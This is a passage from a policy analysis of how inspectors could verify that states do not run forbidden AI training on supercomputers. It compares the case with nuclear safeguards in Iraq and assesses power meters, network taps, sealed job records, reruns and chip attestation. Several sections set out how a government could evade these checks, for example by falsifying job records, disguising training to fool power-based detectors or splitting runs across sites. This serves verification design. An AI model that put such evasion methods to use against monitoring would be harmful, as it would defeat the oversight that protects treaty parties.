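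Outside datasets can't fill the gap. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, a public dataset from a research group that tracks AI hardware, anonymises Chinese systems and rounds their specifications, so an inspector couldn't match an entry to a declared machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but that this hasn't reduced the coverage of its data. *GPU Clusters* might still be useful for checking whether a national total is plausible.

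### Company data centres

Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, which leaves at most 20 percent for the public sector. The total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold. If those rates continued for another year, the public share would be about 14 percent in 2026.

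These percentages are approximate because owners report their clusters unevenly. A separate count of chip ownership supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Allocation programs cover only part of the public share, which also includes classified machines and machines whose owners award time without peer review. Even perfect records from INCITE, ALCC and EuroHPC would therefore cover well under a fifth of the world's AI computing. With such records, an inspectorate could avoid spending much time on ordinary science, but most of its work would be in company data centres.

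Companies keep records too. A cloud provider has to know which customer used which chips, and for how long, to bill for them. A developer that trains its own models has to divide its chips among teams. But neither needs to submit a written purpose to outside experts in advance, so an inspectorate would have to rely on something like Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting, with re-run workloads as evidence.

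Some company machines also do the kind of work that national centres do. Eni, an Italian energy company, owns the sixth- and eighth-fastest machines on the June 2026 list, and the faster one uses the same accelerators as El Capitan. Italy might want to declare these machines as scientific computing, but they have no allocation program, so it would have to build the project files from Eni's internal plans and job records.

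### Records by type of machine

Where the operator has published little, the third column gives the records it would need to run the machine or charge for it.

| Machine type | Who assigns the time | Records that exist or probably exist | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor-owned machines at Oak Ridge | Air Force or NOAA | Job records, sponsor's work plans | General purpose, and Gaea's approximate speed |
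| Classified machines such as El Capitan | Weapons laboratories and a joint committee | Proposals, monthly use by project, yearly briefing | Assignment rules from 2015, benchmark speeds |
| Unclassified Livermore machines | Livermore, through competition, internal funding or sale | Proposals or purchase records, job records | Routes to access, sizes of competitive awards |
| Lux, Genesis half | Department of Energy | Grant applications, Slurm and Kubernetes logs | Project announcements, total node-hours |
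| Lux, paid half | Oak Ridge and AMD | Contracts, Slurm and Kubernetes logs | Minimum purchase and general terms |
| Solstice and Equinox | Department of Energy and partners, division not announced | Partnership agreements | Number of chips, names of partners |
| Fugaku | Largely HPCI | Proposals, job records, final reports | Project lists and reports |
| British AI Research Resource | Public bodies | Applications, job records | Calls for applications |
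| LineShine | Shenzhen centre, process unclear | Job records, probably applications | Location, processors, speed and power |
| Company data centres | Owner or paying customer | Bills, internal plans, job records | Outside estimates of capacity and ownership |

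## What a state could falsify, and what would expose it

An audit of users works only if the facility that hands over the job records is honest. A government is better placed than any user to hide a training run, because it may own the machine, employ the people who run it and pay many of the scientists who use it. The US Department of Energy nearly fills all three roles on Frontier, and it also approves the INCITE awards. Nothing suggests that it has abused these roles, but inspectors from a rival country would need to know what prevents it from doing so.

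### Whose word each record rests on

| Record | Whose word it rests on | Could one government order falsify it? | Outside evidence that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Applicants | Yes, if they all answer to the government | Reviewers, co-investigators abroad |
| Review | Outside experts, with facility staff for the technical part | Only the technical part | Reviewers, reports sent to applicants |
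| Award | Facility managers and the department | Yes | Saved copies of the public list, rival applicants |
| Job record | Facility | Yes | Users' own logs, independent electricity readings |
| Usage total | Facility | Yes | The machine's capacity, independent electricity readings |
| Project report | Principal investigator | Yes, if the investigator cooperates | Collaborators abroad, stored output, papers |
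| Publication | Authors and journal referees | Only what the authors write | Scientists who repeat the calculation |

The job record is the weakest of these because the usage totals and the annual assessment both come from it. If somebody falsified the job records at the start, the later documents would still agree with one another, so their agreement would not show that they were accurate. Adding up the rows of the 2024 assessment exposed a Summit total copied from the wrong year, but it could not have exposed false figures that were consistent with one another.

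The peer review records are the hardest for a state to control. INCITE sends every applicant at least three panel reports and two technical assessments, so research groups in other countries hold copies that no government can recall. But applicants don't receive the panels' ratings or rankings, and the awards committee can weigh considerations other than the panels' views, so an outsider can't tell whether the reviewers rated a winning project highly. An inspectorate should therefore ask for the ranked lists.

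A state can easily falsify an award when the committee makes it, but changing it afterwards is much harder because anyone can save a dated copy of the public list. Project reports lack this protection, since the principal investigator sends them to the facility and nobody outside it needs to see them.

A European host government would have less control over the paperwork. Finland hosts LUMI but does not award its time alone, so it could not rewrite a Polish proposal or a Belgian review without help. But a single operator writes the job records for all users, so Finland could have them falsified with one order.

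### How the programs make lying harder

The people behind a false INCITE project would have to tell the same story in the proposal, every quarterly report and any renewal application, and again if an inspector interviewed them two years later. Real projects also leave a lot of incidental evidence, such as questions to the facility's consultant, failed jobs and conference talks. A government could invent some of this, but each addition would involve more people and give inspectors another detail to check.

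Proposals and job records from before negotiations began are especially useful. If the inspectorate obtained copies, a government would have to keep any later falsehood consistent with documents it could no longer change.

Reviewers outside the United States also read INCITE proposals. According to INCITE, 10 to 15 percent of its panelists usually work abroad, which would be 11 to 16 of the 109 external experts for the 2026 awards. Each can read every proposal in the panel's field, except where they have a conflict of interest. If the government later showed inspectors a different proposal, one of these reviewers might remember the original. INCITE keeps reviewers anonymous, so the inspectorate would need their names in confidence.

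Foreign users, unlike reviewers, know roughly which jobs they ran, and many keep their own logs. An inspector could ask a sample of them for job numbers and node-hours, then compare these with the facility's records. This would show whether the facility had attributed hours to a team that never used them, at least if the number of hours was large.

Competition for time also makes big losses noticeable. INCITE keeps no time in reserve and has historically rejected between two-thirds and three-quarters of new proposals. If a training run took over all of Frontier for the 2.6 days it would need to reach the strictest draft limit, every other team's jobs would stop and people would ask why. But users would probably not notice if the same 600,000 node-hours were taken gradually, because they are only 0.7 percent of the time available in a year, and 13 percent of Frontier's time was idle in 2024.

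Some of the facility's staff would probably know if the records were falsified. Its consultants work closely with the INCITE teams, and administrators watch the machine for faults. The INCITE program manager's post alternates between Oak Ridge and Argonne every five years, with a deputy from the other laboratory, so the program's files pass through more than one institution. But both laboratories belong to the same department, which limits their staff's independence.

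### What the programs leave open

Reviewers never see job records. They judge whether a plan is good science, and most finish before the first job runs. Those who review renewals see how many node-hours a team reports having used, but not what the nodes computed. A panel made up entirely of foreigners would see no more than this.

The facility also writes the only meter, so nothing in the programs would contradict a false report that some nodes were idle.

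A real scientific project would be the hardest cover to expose, because part of its computing time could go to something else even if everything outsiders had checked was true. Only evidence about the jobs themselves could reveal this diversion.

A government could also avoid peer review by using discretionary time, a weapons laboratory or an undeclared machine. At 30 percent hardware utilisation, 1,000 H100 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. Scher and Thiergart warn that an adversary could split a large run among several harmless-looking sites, and that better methods of distributed training may make it unsafe to exempt sites with only hundreds of chips.

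The programs probably make a peer-reviewed project with foreign members an unattractive place to hide a forbidden training run, so an inspectorate could reasonably spend less time on such projects. But it could not conclude from their good records that the government had done no forbidden training, because a careful government would have put the run somewhere else.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq is the standard example of a state whose declared material passed inspection while an undeclared program went ahead. Before the Gulf War, the IAEA had safeguards on the country's research reactor fuel, including highly enriched uranium for the Tamuz-2 and IRT-5000 reactors. After the bombing, inspectors feared that Iraq had moved and hidden the fuel. Finding it was among the first objectives of the IAEA's Action Team, according to the agency's account of the 1991 inspections. Britain's Iraq Inquiry reported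 that the agency accounted for all the safeguarded fuel and removed it from the country, including the highly enriched uranium that Iraq had planned to divert to a "crash programme".

The declared fuel was only part of Iraq's nuclear effort. In July 1991, Iraq admitted to undeclared programs for converting and enriching uranium. It denied any work on weapons until that October, when it acknowledged weapons research at Al Tuwaitha, according to IAEA reports reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Iraqi officials later told the IAEA that nearly all their work on one enrichment method had also taken place at Tuwaitha. Iraq's research reactors were on the same site, so the undeclared work took place close to buildings that inspectors knew well.

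Fuel accounts did not expose Iraq's nuclear program, and ordinary inspections missed much that overhead images and a well-placed insider's departure helped reveal. The press had speculated about the program for years, but the IAEA had no hard information, and national governments held what little existed. Images from member states led inspectors to an army barracks where Iraq had moved equipment from another site. Further disclosures followed in August 1995, after Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left the country.

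From 1992, the IAEA's governing board endorsed a series of stronger measures. The agency could apply some under its existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol provided. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) covers the groundwork from 1991 to 1996. Under the protocol, a state must declare related research, manufacturing and buildings as well as nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit other places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared work.

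The IAEA can draw a conclusion about undeclared material and activities, as well as declared material, only when a state has both a safeguards agreement and the protocol fully in force. In its statement for 2006, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, it found only that declared material had remained in peaceful use in 78 states that had safeguards agreements but no protocol. An AI inspectorate could word its findings the same way. If it had examined only the machines on a state's list, its finding should cover only those machines.

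Even very intrusive inspections leave some doubt. In a report on Iraq, the IAEA cautioned that any countrywide search for things that are easy to hide or disguise would leave some uncertainty. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from a US national laboratory, contrasts the Action Team's inspections in Iraq with ordinary safeguards. Iraq had just lost a war, and a state that joined an AI agreement voluntarily would be unlikely to grant inspectors the sweeping powers the Action Team had.

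Computing differs from nuclear fuel in several ways, most of which make the inspectorate's job harder. To use its safeguarded fuel in a bomb, Iraq would have had to take it out of storage, and inspectors would have found it missing at the next count. A supercomputer can train a forbidden model without any chips being removed, so counting the chips can't reveal the misuse.

Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. South Africa built seven nuclear devices and secretly dismantled them by 1991, two years before it declared them, according to SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm research institute. Inspectors who came afterwards could still examine material and equipment. Computing time leaves no comparable material to sample. The IAEA could remove Iraq's fuel, but a government can copy a trained model in minutes, so inspectors who find one copy may not have found them all.

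The small number of factories that make the most advanced chips helps the inspectorate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen in 2023. Sales records from so few producers could reveal a large undeclared machine before it ran a job.

### Which remedy covers which weakness

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are among the least mature. The ratings in this table combine that assessment with later test results. The costs are rough estimates.

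| Remedy | What it protects | Maturity in late 2026 | Cost in secrecy | Cost to scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent electricity meters | Mainly completeness | Usable for idle nodes; recognising training is still research | Reveals when the machine is busy | Almost none |
| Network taps | Mainly completeness | Design without a hardware trial | Inspectors normally see only fingerprints of files | More data to keep |
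| Sealed job records | Both, against later changes | Standard software, but no known trial for this use | Almost none until somebody opens a record | Almost none |
| Reruns chosen by inspectors | Correctness | Feasible for open scientific codes | Inspectors need code and input data | Perhaps a day for each job, plus node-hours |
| Hardware that attests to its use | Both, on equipped chips | Needs research and new chips | Low if the design works | Possibly slower jobs |
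| Protected reporting by staff | Both | Possible now, but untested under an AI agreement | High at sites with classified work | Occasional interviews |

### Independent power readings

A meter that the inspectorate controls is most useful for checking idle nodes. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an idle A100 chip drew between 63 and 96 watts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same researchers, reports about 370 watts for a fully busy A100. The inspectorate would need to measure Frontier's AMD chips separately, but a difference of this size should show whether nodes recorded as idle were training a model. That would address the largest gap in Frontier's 2024 account, the 11.2 million idle node-hours.

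Busy nodes are much harder to check. Kimpson and colleagues describe the energy a chip uses as

*E* = *r*₁*C*₁ + *r*₂*C*₂ + *E*₀

Here *C*₁ is the number of declared operations, *C*₂ the number of hidden ones, *r*₁ and *r*₂ the energy each kind of operation takes, and *E*₀ the energy used by everything else, such as idle power and cooling. The meter measures only the total, *E*. On the A100, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the number format and data, and twofold even within one common 16-bit format. The same reading can therefore fit either a job with high energy per operation and no hidden work, or a job with low energy per operation and hidden work running beside it.

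In the worst case, a meter combined with a check of the declared number format could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. This upper bound can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. In experiments, the team hid work worth 0.41 of capacity without changing the total energy. Rerunning the declared work would lower the bound to 0.34. Assuming that the hidden work resembles a real language model lowers it to 0.071, and excluding the lowest idle readings lowers it to 0.059.

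These reductions depend on knowing the chip's clock speed while the job ran, and nobody yet has a deployable way to measure that independently. Without that measurement, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1. Even the best figure, 0.059, is too loose for the strictest draft. If it applied to Frontier, which nobody has tested, it would amount to about 2.7×10^25 FLOP in 2024, 27 times that draft's limit.

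Another approach is to look at the pattern of power use instead of the total. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent for the hardest of four disguises, but an extra rule raised it to at least 98 percent.

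Frontier would need 39,424 probes to have one on each accelerator. A single meter for the whole facility would be far simpler to install, and Kimpson and colleagues tested one on simulated data. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. A meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of windows, but the method still detected 87 percent of those runs within a day.

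This method is awkward to use on supercomputers. The simulation compared training with a data centre answering users' requests, but many scientific codes, like training, calculate and exchange data in a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues list such loops as a source of false alarms, and Ansari doubts that power readings alone can tell AI training from climate or molecular simulation. *Minos* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. On an AMD MI300X, LSMS, a materials-science code, stayed near idle power most of the time, with occasional bursts, while a language model answering requests produced spikes throughout. But that comparison didn't include training, and other simulations may look more like training than LSMS does.

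Disguising a training run also slows it down, which helps the people checking the records. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. At those rates, a run that needed 600,000 node-hours would need between about 830,000 and 2 million, and a government would have to account for the extra hours too.

The method best suited to a declaration checks whether a job matches what was declared, rather than trying to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work on one H200 and trained a detector to flag anything different. The detector was given no examples of training, yet it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

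A supercomputing centre would find this hard to maintain. Inspectors would have to record every permitted code, preferably on several days, because a detector trained on a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. If the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the detector could learn to accept training and give no warning. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recordings, then test the detector with training they had arranged themselves. A scientist who had merely changed codes could also set off an alarm. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't by itself show a violation.

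### Network taps and sealed records

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable between a computing cluster and the outside world. The device calculates hashes of the traffic, which serve as fingerprints, and sends only these to the inspectorate, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick a hash at random and require the operator to produce the matching file in a secure facility. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, about 3,200 such checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

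Nobody has yet demonstrated the device in hardware, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build one in a few months. They designed it for companies that answer chatbot requests. A science centre may instead send out petabytes of simulation results, and somebody would have to keep all of them for as long as the agreement required. The device also can't stop hidden training, but it makes the finished model harder to take away, provided that inspectors can be sure the building has no other connection.

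Job records would be much easier to protect against undetected changes. Every hour, the facility could send the inspectorate a hash of the records it had just written. When inspectors later received the full records, they could recalculate the hashes and check whether any entry had changed. If the facility also numbered its jobs consecutively, a missing record would leave a gap in the numbering. This would require only ordinary software, and the hashes would reveal nothing about anyone's research.

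A seal can show that a record hasn't changed since it was sealed, but not that the record was true to begin with. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a design for checking work on a company's private AI models, uses hashes to confirm that stored data hasn't changed, then repeats selected parts of the calculation to check that the data was right in the first place. If supercomputer records were sealed, a government that wanted to falsify them would have to do so before it knew which jobs inspectors would pick or what a foreign user would later show them. That seems a large benefit for so little effort, and a centre could start sealing its records before any treaty existed.

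### Reruns and chips that report on themselves

Inspectors can test a sealed record by choosing a job and rerunning part of it. If the government controls the original machine, the inspectors should do this elsewhere. LUMI uses the same accelerators as Frontier, so it could repeat many Frontier jobs with little extra programming. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI services, in which several providers run the same work and only one of them has to be honest.

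A successful rerun shows that the declared code produces the declared result, but not that the original job ran at the recorded time, since somebody could have prepared the result later. The facility could reduce this doubt by sealing a fingerprint of each job's output as soon as the job ended. For open science, where teams can share their code and input data, reruns are probably the best check on correctness available now. However, Scher and Thiergart did not consider partial reruns ready as a general check on AI data centres.

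Chips that report what they compute would in theory make most of this unnecessary. Today's accelerators already measure their own power use, temperature and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on more than 100 hours of such readings from 152 workloads, including 59 disguised training runs. Gargiulo and Kulp give its average accuracy as 98.2 percent, falling to 42.6 percent for the disguise that was hardest to detect. They also note that the operator's software collects the readings and could replace them with old or invented ones. The classifier could therefore help an honest centre catch users who disguise training runs, but it offers little protection against falsification by the centre's own government.

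To attest to how it was used, a chip would have to sign its readings with a secret key that the operator can't reach. Nvidia's H100 has such a key for other purposes. The key is installed during manufacture, so a software update couldn't add one to a chip made without it. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop governance features of this kind, then another four years for enough of the chips to enter use. On that schedule, attestation would be a requirement for the next generation of supercomputers and couldn't be used to check Frontier.

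Inspectors would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. That might be acceptable when the machine and its chips come from different countries. But if the inspected state's own companies design the chips, its government could influence both the machine and the signature meant to verify it.

### Staff, and machines that nobody declared

A member of staff may know about a false project or a second machine in another building, which no meter on Frontier could detect. Hussein Kamel's defection from Iraq showed how much insiders can reveal. Insiders would need a way to report directly to the inspectorate, and the agreement would have to forbid the government from punishing anyone who used it, including under secrecy laws. Staff might still not trust that promise, particularly in a country without independent courts. Foreign users would have less to fear once they had gone home.

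Reports can be mistaken or malicious, and Kimpson and colleagues note that interviews and whistleblower programs depend on trusting the operator's personnel. The inspectorate should treat a report as a reason to examine particular jobs or rooms. A lack of reports is even weaker evidence, since the few people who know about a secret run may be the ones most loyal to the government.

To look for undeclared machines, Baker and colleagues suggest combining site inspections with satellite and infrared images and information from companies that supply data centres. They also borrow the IAEA's practice of comparing a facility's design with the facility as built. At a supercomputing centre, inspectors could check that the plans contain no hidden rooms and that cameras cover the places where chips enter and leave. Inspectors could do much of this with existing methods and without taking scientists'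 time. Classified machines on the same site would be the main difficulty, and inspectors might have to settle for counting their chips and reading the power meter.
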